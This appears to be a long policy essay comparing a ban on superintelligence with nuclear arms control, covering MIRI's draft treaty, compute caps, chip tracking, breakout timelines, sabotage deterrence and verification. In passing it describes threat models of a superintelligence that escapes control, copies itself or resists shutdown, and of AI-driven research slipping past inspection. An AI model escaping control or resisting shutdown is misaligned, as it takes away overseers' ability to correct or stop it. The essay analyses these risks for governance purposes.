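Most nuclear campaigns opposed weapons that governments already had. Nobody has superintelligence, so nobody would have to give it up, which makes a ban easier. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), draws this contrast with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and cites the protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for acting early. The precedent is weak because the protocol bans states from using or transferring such lasers but not from developing them, and no army expected them to win a war.

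Superintelligence does not exist, but models that may lead to it do, and Finke (2026) estimates in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A ban that froze both countries' progress would preserve that lead, and Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan partly because it seemed to preserve an American lead in nuclear weapons. It may also be hard to tell when someone has built superintelligence. In 1949, paper filters on American and British aircraft caught radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test, and some senior American officials still refused to believe the test had happened. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, any similar instrument is unlikely to reveal the first superintelligence.

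AI is also harder to stop because it is a general tool, whereas a bomb has one purpose. Klyman and Piliero point out in *AI and the A-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) that a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. By contrast, the same AI system might help a scientist find a drug and a terrorist make a neurotoxin. The line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons is less clear than they suggest, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But AI lacks even a blurred line between its peaceful and dangerous uses.

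In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel compares AI to industrialisation. He would ban destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and leave the general technology alone. That makes sense as long as a person is using the AI, but it does little about a superintelligence that has escaped control, because there would be no user to punish. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can also reply that they want to prohibit only one kind of AI, although the American bill shows how hard it is to write a definition that spares today's chatbots.

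Most people would lose nothing if their government had fewer warheads, but more than a billion people use AI, and many would notice if it stopped improving. Finke therefore likens limits on AI partly to environmental treaties, which also restrict profitable activity. AI's wide use and profitability make it harder to stop, but the Montreal Protocol of 1987 offers some hope. Under it, governments phased out CFCs, which people had used every day in refrigerators and aerosol cans. However, manufacturers could sell substitutes for CFCs. The substitute for superintelligence would be weaker AI, and whether people accepted it would depend on how much they thought they were missing.

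The military value of AI may also differ from that of nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published in AI Frontiers, argues that even one crude bomb transforms a state's position, whereas AI becomes gradually more useful as it improves. The article allows that superintelligence might be an exception. If it is right about AI short of superintelligence, a country slightly behind its rival is not defenceless and can accept some restraint. But every further improvement brings some advantage, so there is no obvious place to stop.

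### Who builds it, and from what

Governments built every nuclear weapon, but companies build nearly all the leading AI models. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models from firms and two from governments in 2023, and they expect firms to look for loopholes in any controls. McNamara's 2024 paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, adds that AI experts are closer to commercial interests than the scientists on government nuclear programmes were.

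A ban may be easier to impose, though, when the builders are private companies, because a government can order a company to stop, whereas nobody could order Stalin to. Patel lists some of the ways Washington can put pressure on AI companies. It controls permits for the power plants that data centres need, enforces competition law, and buys from the firms that supply AI companies with chips and money. In early 2026 the Department of War declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. This is evidence that the government can put heavy pressure on an AI company, but not that it wants to stop one, since it was demanding to use AI more widely.

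Some people conclude from the nuclear comparison that the state should take over AI development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called it "an insane proposition" that a start-up would be allowed to develop superintelligence. The journalist Derek Thompson asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, why private firms should build something that its makers compare to the bomb. Clark replied that Anthropic had worked for years with the National Nuclear Security Administration to test AI's knowledge of nuclear technology. That is a good example of cooperation, but it does not explain why a company should build the technology. A state takeover could also make a halt harder to achieve, because governments routinely restrict companies, but only South Africa has given up nuclear weapons that it built itself.

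Both technologies depend on scarce physical inputs, which makes them easier to stop. Klyman and Piliero consider this the one fortunate similarity, and note that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the computing power. AI Frontiers' critics reply that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Smugglers have taken advanced chips to China, and Chinese firms may eventually learn to make their own. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

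The main bottleneck in making a nuclear weapon is the plant that turns ore into bomb material, so AI Frontiers' critics exaggerate the contrast with AI when they describe nuclear technology as dependent on rare raw materials. Fewer countries can make the most advanced AI chips than can enrich uranium. The important difference is that a trained model, unlike a bomb, is a file that can be copied. McNamara expects much of AI to be easy to replicate once somebody has paid for the innovation, and Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply strip the safeguards from a model. Control over inputs could therefore help prevent the first superintelligence, but it would do much less to stop a leaked one from spreading. Prevention looks more promising than non-proliferation for superintelligence, whereas efforts against nuclear weapons did more to limit their spread than to prevent the first one.

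### Who believes in the danger, and who would suffer

Finke argues that governments accepted the unprecedented intrusion of IAEA inspectors because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war. Kennedy reportedly thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war. There is less agreement about AI. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster such as human extinction. That is alarming, but about half the respondents or more put the chance lower, and such disagreement makes a halt harder to achieve.

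Agreement about nuclear weapons also took a long time. Truman and Stalin both knew what had happened to Hiroshima, but they could not agree on controls in 1946. McNamara notes that it took about 25 years to get from the first bombs to a working non-proliferation treaty. Campaigners against superintelligence can therefore start without a consensus, but they may have to build one without a war or a near miss to prompt it.

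Some critics think the nuclear comparison suggests the wrong kind of danger. In an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack liken AI to nuclear winter, the worldwide cold and crop failure that could follow a nuclear war, instead of to the war itself. *Today's AI Threat*, the summary published by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, describes disinformation and polarisation as chains of disruption that have already begun. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack warn that uncritically equating AI with a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race dangerous. This is a good criticism of how people talk about present AI, but it does not show that a superintelligence would do its damage slowly. It does raise a problem for campaigners, because gradual harm may never produce a moment when everyone agrees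 to stop.

Superintelligence also differs from the bomb in that it could threaten its own developer. *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Lord Browne's commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, calls a bomb "an instrument rather than an agent". A bomb cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down. Roussel and colleagues treat uncontrolled superintelligence as a harm to the developer and its rivals alike. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, concludes that no country has an interest in building something that could wipe out humanity.

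The best reason to think that superintelligence could be easier to stop than nuclear weapons is that racing to build it could be a bad bet even for the winner. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. On that assumption, a state certain to win should still expect a net loss from racing if a catastrophe would be more than about 5.7 times as bad as a safe victory would be good (0.85 ÷ 0.15).

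The first of two difficulties is that builders have to believe in the risk. Before the first nuclear test, Browne recalls, some scientists feared that it would set fire to the atmosphere and destroy the planet. They did the calculations, found this extremely unlikely and went ahead. Nobody can do such a calculation for superintelligence, so an optimistic builder can assume that the answer would be reassuring.

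The other difficulty is that governments may accept the risk. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that defeat was worse than the risk of nuclear war. An official who thinks defeat is as bad as extinction would rather build superintelligent AI with a 30 per cent risk of losing control than hold back with a 40 per cent risk of defeat.

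Talk of an arms race makes that attitude more likely. McNamara warns that leaders who describe AI this way intensify the competition. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the description is accurate. They see much less secrecy than in the nuclear race, and no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also note that the United States has let Nvidia sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions, which would be odd in an arms race.

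### What the movements have had to work with

The campaigns differ as well as the technologies. The table compares the campaign against superintelligence with the two largest mass campaigns against nuclear weapons.

| | Atmospheric test ban | Nuclear Freeze | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible harm** | Fallout in milk and children's teeth | Fear of war, but no new disaster | Hacking by AI agents, but no mass deaths |
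| **Demand** | Stop exploding bombs in the air | Stop testing, producing and deploying | Do not build AI above a disputed level |
| **Who could grant it** | Three governments | Two governments | A few companies and, above all, the American and Chinese governments |
| **Allies inside** | Kennedy's science adviser | Many members of Congress | AI company staff and some legislators |
| **Time** | Each delay meant more fallout | Each delay meant more weapons | Possibly only a few years before it is too late |

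Klyman and Piliero hope governments will regulate AI without first needing a disaster like Hiroshima. Such a disaster might not help, since Hiroshima encouraged both talks on controlling nuclear weapons and the Soviet bomb project. If a superintelligence caused the disaster, it might also be too late for a campaign to stop it. Campaigners therefore have to rely on smaller incidents, like the attack on Hugging Face.

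The Freeze campaign's demand was short enough to fit into one sentence: the two superpowers should verifiably stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In December 1982 the United Nations passed two resolutions calling for this by overwhelming margins (Waging Nonviolence, 2012). Even so, the simplicity of the demand was not enough to win it. "Don't build superintelligence" is even shorter, but inspectors can count warheads, whereas nobody agrees how to measure how close superintelligence is.

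Like the Freeze, a halt to superintelligence would depend mainly on two governments, in this case those of the United States and China. Campaigners therefore know whom to persuade, but that helps little if the leader disagrees with them, as Reagan did about the Freeze and Trump does about superintelligence.

Campaigners against superintelligent AI may find expert allies more easily than campaigners against nuclear weapons did. The government forbade the scientists of the Manhattan Project to discuss policy, while AI researchers can sign letters, resign and talk to reporters. McNamara credits experts with helping to persuade the Biden administration to replace voluntary guidelines with binding safety rules in October 2023. But in January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that contained those rules, so the experts' success did not outlast Biden's term. Many AI researchers also own shares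 in the companies they would have to restrain, which gives them a reason to stay quiet that Szilárd did not have.

Time is the campaign's biggest disadvantage. Nine years passed between the Castle Bravo test and the test ban treaty, seven between Forsberg's *Call* and the INF Treaty, and ten between ICAN's founding and the prohibition treaty. If the campaign that began with the letter of March 2023 takes as long, it will win a treaty between 2030 and 2033. ControlAI thinks superintelligence could arrive before 2030. Amodei similarly says that Congress can take several years to pass legislation, long enough for AI to go from an amusing toy to what he calls a "country of geniuses". But governments can move faster when they want to, as they did in the final ten days of the test ban talks in 1963.

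### Which nuclear campaign each demand resembles

A ban on superintelligence before anyone builds it most resembles the 1945 and 1946 proposals for international control of the bomb, made when only one country had it or was close to having it. Hatz notes that some scholars have revived that idea for AI. Nobody would have a superintelligence to give up, so today's campaigners avoid the 1946 problem of who disarms first. But by 1946 nobody could deny that the bomb worked, whereas opponents of a ban can still say superintelligence is science fiction.

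A pause is more like the Freeze, because under both, two rivals would stop where they are, accept inspection, and keep what they have. Forsberg could argue that the superpowers were roughly equal, which is less true of American and Chinese AI. But frozen nuclear arsenals could still have destroyed both countries, whereas a pause would prevent superintelligence for as long as it lasted.

The Freeze is no guide to how a pause should end, because AI, unlike nuclear weapons, might become safe with further research. Finke studied the exit terms of treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that they mostly cover a single state leaving and that none sets conditions for ending the whole agreement. Finke recommends that an AI agreement run for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. States could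 withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the time taken by the fastest construction of a frontier data centre. That would give the others time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then gather a coalition of states. If the United States and China stayed out, the main builders would be free to continue. The 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons has a similar limitation, since the nuclear powers have not joined it and it has not eliminated any warheads.

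A coalition to stop superintelligent AI could have leverage that ICAN's coalition lacked, because AI companies keep needing new chips. The nuclear powers already had their bombs when ICAN started, so members of the prohibition treaty had little to withhold from them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most advanced chips and depends on machines from ASML, a Dutch company. A coalition that included Taiwan and the Netherlands could therefore slow American AI companies down. But both rely on the United States for their defence, and no ally under American nuclear protection has joined the prohibition treaty, so they probably wouldn't defy the United States over AI either.

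### Two popular inferences

Preventing a technology is different from removing it, so the common argument that nobody can stop AI because nobody ever abolished nuclear weapons is flawed. Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) argues that governments keep nuclear weapons partly because the weapons seem to make major wars rarer, even though relying on them forever would end in catastrophe. By the time people widely recognised the danger, countries had built their defence around the bomb and found it hard to give up. No country yet depends on superintelligence for its defence. The argument also leaves out the twenty or so states that considered building a bomb and stopped.

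The history of nuclear weapons includes one attempt to prevent the first bomb, and it failed. That is discouraging for anyone who wants to prevent the first superintelligence. But the attempt took place during a world war, when many of the bomb's builders feared that Hitler would get one first, and a single case cannot show how often prevention fails.

The world has survived many failures in controlling nuclear weapons, and that took a lot of luck. The opposite argument, that governments can control AI because they controlled nuclear weapons, leaves this out. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw a warning of five incoming American missiles, judged it false and broke protocol by not reporting it. Patel thinks a report might have led to a retaliatory strike that killed hundreds of millions. Nuclear safety depends on people like Petrov and on locks that stop anyone from firing a weapon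 without authority. As the Modern War Institute's essay points out, nuclear safety is a matter of controlling people, while AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers.

The two cases also differ in what counts as success. Since the NPT took effect in 1970, four more states have built nuclear weapons (India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea), an average of one every 14 years. Most people rightly consider that a good record. If new builders of superintelligence appeared at random at the same rate under a ban, the chance of ten years without one would be about 49 per cent (*e*<sup>−10/14</sup>). The real rate could be lower, because fewer organisations can build frontier AI than could have built a bomb, or higher, because the profits are larger. Anyone who thinks a single superintelligence could be fatal needs a ban that works considerably better than non-proliferation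 has.

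## Whether a halt could be verified and enforced

For a ban to work better than non-proliferation has, governments must be able to find a secret project and stop it before it succeeds. Detailed proposals for a halt start with chips and data centres, because inspectors can count chips and visit data centres but cannot see an idea for a better algorithm or tell how dangerous a model is by looking at its weights.

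### Why chips come first

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty MIRI published in November 2025, notes that Nvidia designs the great majority of these chips and TSMC makes most of them, probably in only two or three plants. Two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. China has a growing supply chain of its own, but building a new supply chain takes years and is hard to hide.

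Large data centres are also hard to hide. One H100 chip draws 700 watts, about as much as the average American home, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can see the power lines, the substations and the waste heat. A state might disguise a data centre as another heavy user of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter, so MIRI suggests inspecting smelters too. In 2025 MIRI judged that intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. It was unsure about sites with 1,000, and thought that clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

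### What MIRI's draft would forbid

The first article of the NPT binds only the nuclear powers. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them, but they may keep their own. In the first article of MIRI's draft, every member promises not to develop superintelligence and to stop anyone within its borders from doing so. Members also give up work that would bring superintelligence materially closer, because nobody knows how close they can safely get. They must help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to prevent its development in states outside the agreement. MIRI wanted a stronger promise than the NPT's because it thinks one superintelligence anywhere would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

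The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test whether an AI meets that definition, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report similarly made any secret enrichment plant a violation, whatever its purpose.

MIRI's proposal limits compute only because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities in advance. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> operations, about what 16 H100s can do in a week. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, developers would have to submit their code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Training above 10<sup>24</sup> would be illegal, with exemptions for things like medical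 AI and self-driving cars. That limit is a tenth of the threshold in Sanders and Casar's pause, and several well-known models of 2025 exceeded it, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. People could keep using those models but could add no more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations of further training.

To enforce these limits, each member would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) and move it to a declared site within 120 days. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Each member would submit a register of its chips, with serial numbers where possible, update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so that nobody could hide working chips by reporting them as broken. Inspectors would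 also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

The 120-day deadline looks optimistic even by MIRI's own estimates. In an appendix, MIRI expects clusters of more than 10,000 H100s to be monitored on day 1 and those of more than 100 by day 100, but it allows two years for the smallest clusters. Most of the chips are in the largest clusters, which makes this delay less important.

Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. With the methods of 2025, training a model required much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so slow cables could prevent large-scale training while still letting people use existing AI. Inspectors could also rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Monitoring devices inside the chips would be less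 intrusive, but MIRI expected it to take two to five years to develop devices that were secure against a capable state.

This part of the draft is the most out of date. In August 2025, MIRI thought that existing models could not do much to bring superintelligence closer just by running, so inspectors mainly had to look for training. That is doubtful now, because AI appears to have contributed to the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A data centre could now obey every rule on training while running many copies of a model that search for better algorithms. To prevent that, inspectors would have to see what the models were working on, and companies and governments would resist this much more than they would resist a change of cables.

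### Inspections, vetoes and force

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each had a veto. A member that suspected a secret site in another country could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve every inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block visits to their own sites. The host would also have to approve the inspectors. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, the same number of visits that the United States usually asked Khrushchev to accept.

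The veto is a serious weakness, but a country that used it would confirm its rival's suspicions. Under MIRI's draft, members would also promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other means of surveillance, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers. A secret project needs engineers, suppliers and electricians, some of whom may be as afraid of superintelligence as the people looking for the project.

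States that did not join could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If such a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware without asking the council first. The attacking member would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat was over. It could not annex territory, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The same rules would apply to a member caught cheating.

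MIRI cites the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for using force, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to keep a promise not to retaliate if a rival bombed its data centres. The threat of force is therefore plausible against most countries, but much less so against the United States and China, which matter most.

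### How long a cap on compute would last

The main technical objection to a cap on compute is that better algorithms let developers do more with less. Finke accepts that a cap alone would not pause AI, even if it were lower than the amounts companies use today. It would still buy time. Suppose superintelligence would take *C* operations with today's algorithms, the cap allows *A*, and the compute needed halves every *h* months. After *t* months, superintelligence needs *C* ÷ 2<sup>*t*/*h*</sup> operations. That figure falls to the cap when

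*t* = *h* × log<sub>2</sub>(*C* ÷ *A*).

If superintelligence would take a thousand times the permitted compute, and algorithmic progress halves that requirement every eight months, the cap would delay it by about 80 months (9.97 halvings of eight months each). The table shows how the delay changes with the speed of algorithmic progress.

| Speed of algorithmic progress | Halving time | Time bought |
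|---|---|---|
| Illustrative figure | 8 months | 80 months |
| Compute needed falls threefold a year | 7.6 months | 75 months |
| 2.5 times as fast as that | 3 months | 30 months |
| 3 times as fast | 2.5 months | 25 months |
| A fifth as fast | 38 months | 31 years |

The threefold figure, which MIRI's draft uses, is a 2024 estimate of progress before AI did much AI research. The next two rows apply the top of Cotra's range for the recent speed-up in algorithmic progress at Anthropic. A cap that would once have lasted more than six years might now last two or three, though this may be too pessimistic because a strict cap would also leave less compute for experiments.

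Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, so the ratio of 1,000 is a guess. At the 2024 pace of progress, each factor of ten in the ratio would keep the cap effective for about 25 months. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself, according to the estimate MIRI uses. Another such discovery would immediately shorten the time the cap remains effective by nearly two years.

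The treaty's technical body could lower the limits as algorithms improved, but not for long. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the largest unregistered cluster allowed has to shrink at the same rate. It would go from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years, and after that inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers. MIRI doubts that this would be feasible and thinks it shouldn't be done.

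### Banning research

If a ban on research cut the speed of algorithmic progress to a fifth, the same cap would last about 31 years instead of six, as the last row of the table shows. MIRI's draft would therefore prohibit or closely supervise research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, more efficient chips, and methods for training a model across many small sites. Research on specific uses of AI, such as diagnosing diseases, could continue.

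Verifying a halt to AI research would be much harder than counting chips, because an algorithm can exist in someone's head or on a laptop. MIRI proposes keeping track of the researchers. It estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. American and Chinese officials could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Governments could also pay them to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did with Soviet nuclear scientists.

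Enforcement might stop large projects, which need money and staff, but it would probably miss a few people working quietly on an unfamiliar approach. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Models that can do AI research make these headcounts a less useful measure of research capacity, since one researcher with a good model may now do the work of several.

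A research ban would also face legal obstacles. Since 1946 the United States has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The courts have never settled whether that violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. A ban on publishing ideas about machine learning would affect far more people. MIRI admits that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, but argues that letting a handful of people control a superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom.

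Rendall and colleagues doubt that any of this can last once ordinary hardware is enough. They suggest that steering AI, for example towards kinds that help defenders more than attackers, may be more feasible than restricting it. They also want the United States and China to do safety research together, so that if everything else failed, whoever built superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to align it. The United States did something similar in the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

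Their doubt is a strong objection to a permanent ban but a weaker one to a halt of ten or twenty years, particularly if people use the time for the research that Rendall and colleagues recommend.

### Breakout

A state that breaks the agreement succeeds if it finishes building superintelligence before others notice and respond, as in Schelling's world without nuclear weapons. How many chips it needs depends on how much time it has. The next table assumes superintelligence would take 10<sup>27</sup> operations with today's algorithms, a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft. It uses MIRI's figures for the speed of an H100. The last column assumes that algorithms first improve for five years at the 2024 pace.

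| Hidden H100s | How easy to find (MIRI, 2025) | Time needed now | Time needed after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 4 months | 12 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 3 years | 5 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 32 years | 7 weeks |
| 100 | Difficult | 320 years | 16 months |

On these assumptions, a secret project today would need a site big enough for others to find, but after five years of unrestrained research it could use one that they might easily miss. The figures cover a single training run that works the first time. A real project would take longer, but the size of the site it needed would still shrink as research advanced.

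The chips for a secret project may already be in place. MIRI estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. A building with 100,000 of them would be conspicuous. Small groups of chips at scattered sites would be hard to find, but also hard to use together, because training depends on fast connections. The draft therefore restricts research on training across many sites.

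A state with enough legal chips could break the agreement openly. If it kept a million H100s in declared data centres and expelled the inspectors, everyone would know at once, but it could complete the same 10<sup>27</sup> operations in only 12 days. Under the draft's dispute procedure, the accused state would have five days to explain itself. MIRI considered the option of destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them, after which rebuilding might take a decade or more. It decided that the extra warning was not clearly worth losing today's AI.

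Copied weights are even harder to control. Missing plutonium shows up as a shortage in the IAEA's accounts, but copying a model leaves the original in place. MIRI accepts that people will keep using models whose weights are already public, and tries only to prevent substantial further training. But 16 H100s, the largest cluster anyone could keep unregistered, would reach the draft's limit on further training in about ten weeks. A halt would therefore start from the best model anyone could download when it began, and the later it began, the more capable that model would be. At present, such models are only months behind the frontier.

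### How an agreement could end

An agreement needs a safe way to end, partly because states may refuse to sign one that could trap them for ever. Finke compares several possible conditions for relaxing a cap on compute, and each has a drawback:

- **A fixed date** is easy to check but has nothing to do with whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race.
- **A period without AI accidents** proves little about more powerful models, and someone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause an accident on purpose.
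- **A vote by a council of experts** tracks the danger better, but governments may not want to be bound by people who weigh the risks differently.
- **A technical achievement**, such as a mathematical proof that a capable AI will not do certain harmful things, would be more objective, but many developers think such proofs are out of reach.

Finke would therefore leave the conditions to the proposed new organisation, which would have five years to draft them while the cap stayed in force. They would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and the organisation's members would have to agree to them. Governments could then raise the cap in steps instead of abolishing it. If they could not agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the cap by two years or let the agreement end.

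Because the halt in Finke's proposal ends by default, a government that wants to resume has a reason to reject every proposal until the time runs out. MIRI's draft has no end date, so the halt continues unless governments agree that superintelligence is safe. A government that mainly fears extinction should prefer MIRI's default, while one that fears permanently losing the benefits of AI is more likely to sign Finke's. Even five years may be too long for a cap without a research ban, if such a cap really gains only 25 to 30 months.

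The two also differ on withdrawal. Finke proposes four months' notice and assumes that little besides its reputation would keep a state from leaving. MIRI's draft requires a year's notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large clusters and its chip-making equipment. This is meant to stop a state from leaving the way North Korea left the NPT. A small country might comply, but a superpower that had decided to race would be very unlikely to hand over its chips first. MIRI mentions stronger measures, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. These would work without the departing state's consent, but neither government is likely to accept them without a great deal of trust or fear.

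### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, think fear of sabotage may be enough to deter countries from building superintelligence without a treaty. If one country is close to superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. The rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, first with covert operations that spoil the training and, if necessary, by destroying the data centres. The three believe the world is already close to this kind of deterrence.

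*Superintelligence Strategy* also calls on governments to make deterrence through the threat of sabotage more stable. According to Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, they would need to agree on an escalating series of limited responses, build data centres far from cities, distinguish acceptable projects from threatening ones, and use AI to help with inspections. An attack on a remote data centre would be less likely to kill civilians or start a war.

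The threat of sabotage works only if the rival is likely to notice the project, be willing to attack it, and succeed. Suppose a bid for superintelligence is worth 10 if it succeeds and −5 if it is sabotaged, and holding back is worth 0. The bid is then worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage is above two-thirds. If each of the three steps has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all three is only 51 per cent, so the bid is worthwhile. At 90 per cent each, the chance is 73 per cent and the threat works.

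Critics doubt every step of the plan. Mowshowitz argues that governments may not notice what a rival is doing, or may notice but not want to risk a war over it. North Korea bet correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop its bomb. Sabotage might also delay a project by only a few months, and it will get harder for humans as AI does more of the work and checks for errors. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear line to respond to, a nuclear attack, whereas no single event marks the start of a bid for superintelligence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also says that deterrence needs a clear red line and a credible threat, and finds that the plan as it stands does not meet the conditions for stability.

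The other worry is escalation, since the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless, but they think war would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. So the threat of war may be least believable early on, when sabotage would be safest, and most believable when little time is left and both sides are frightened.

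*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja think the right measures could make the impulse to act stabilising. Their first claim is plausible if the superpower understands what is happening, but the critics doubt that it would, and Hendrycks and Khoja cannot simply assume it. States can, however, combine deterrence with a treaty. MIRI's thresholds and declared sites would provide the clear line that deterrence lacks, and a treaty whose inspections either superpower can veto needs some threat behind it. Even Mowshowitz thinks governments should develop the ability to carry out such a plan.

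### What inspectors could check with present means

A low cap on compute lasts longer but is harder to check. By MIRI's figures, 32 H100s running for a year could exceed its limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and a cluster that small is difficult to find. Exceeding a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> in a year would take about 3,200 chips, which intelligence services would be more likely to notice. But the higher limit would shorten the delay by about 50 months at the 2024 pace of progress.

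| What would stop | Could outsiders check it with present means? |
|---|---|
| Sales of new AI chips to unregistered buyers | Largely, if the few manufacturers cooperate |
| Training runs far above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Yes, with inspectors inside the large data centres |
| Training runs just above 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Only in part |
| The use of existing models for AI research | Not reliably |
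| Research on better algorithms | Only large, organised efforts |
| The use of models whose weights are public | No |

Of the restrictions governments might want, a cap on very large training runs is the easiest to check. Denying chips to outsiders is the next easiest, although smugglers have often evaded such controls. Limiting the pace of AI progress is harder to check, because progress depends on algorithms as well as compute. Evaluators embedded in companies could see much of the work on algorithms, but only where the companies let them in.

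Inspectors could verify a pause of two or three years mainly by monitoring chips and large data centres, if the United States and China both admitted them. A ten-year pause would also have to slow research, and nobody has tested a way to check whether research has slowed. Nobody can yet verify a permanent ban, because it would have to keep working after superintelligence no longer required a building large enough for satellites to detect.
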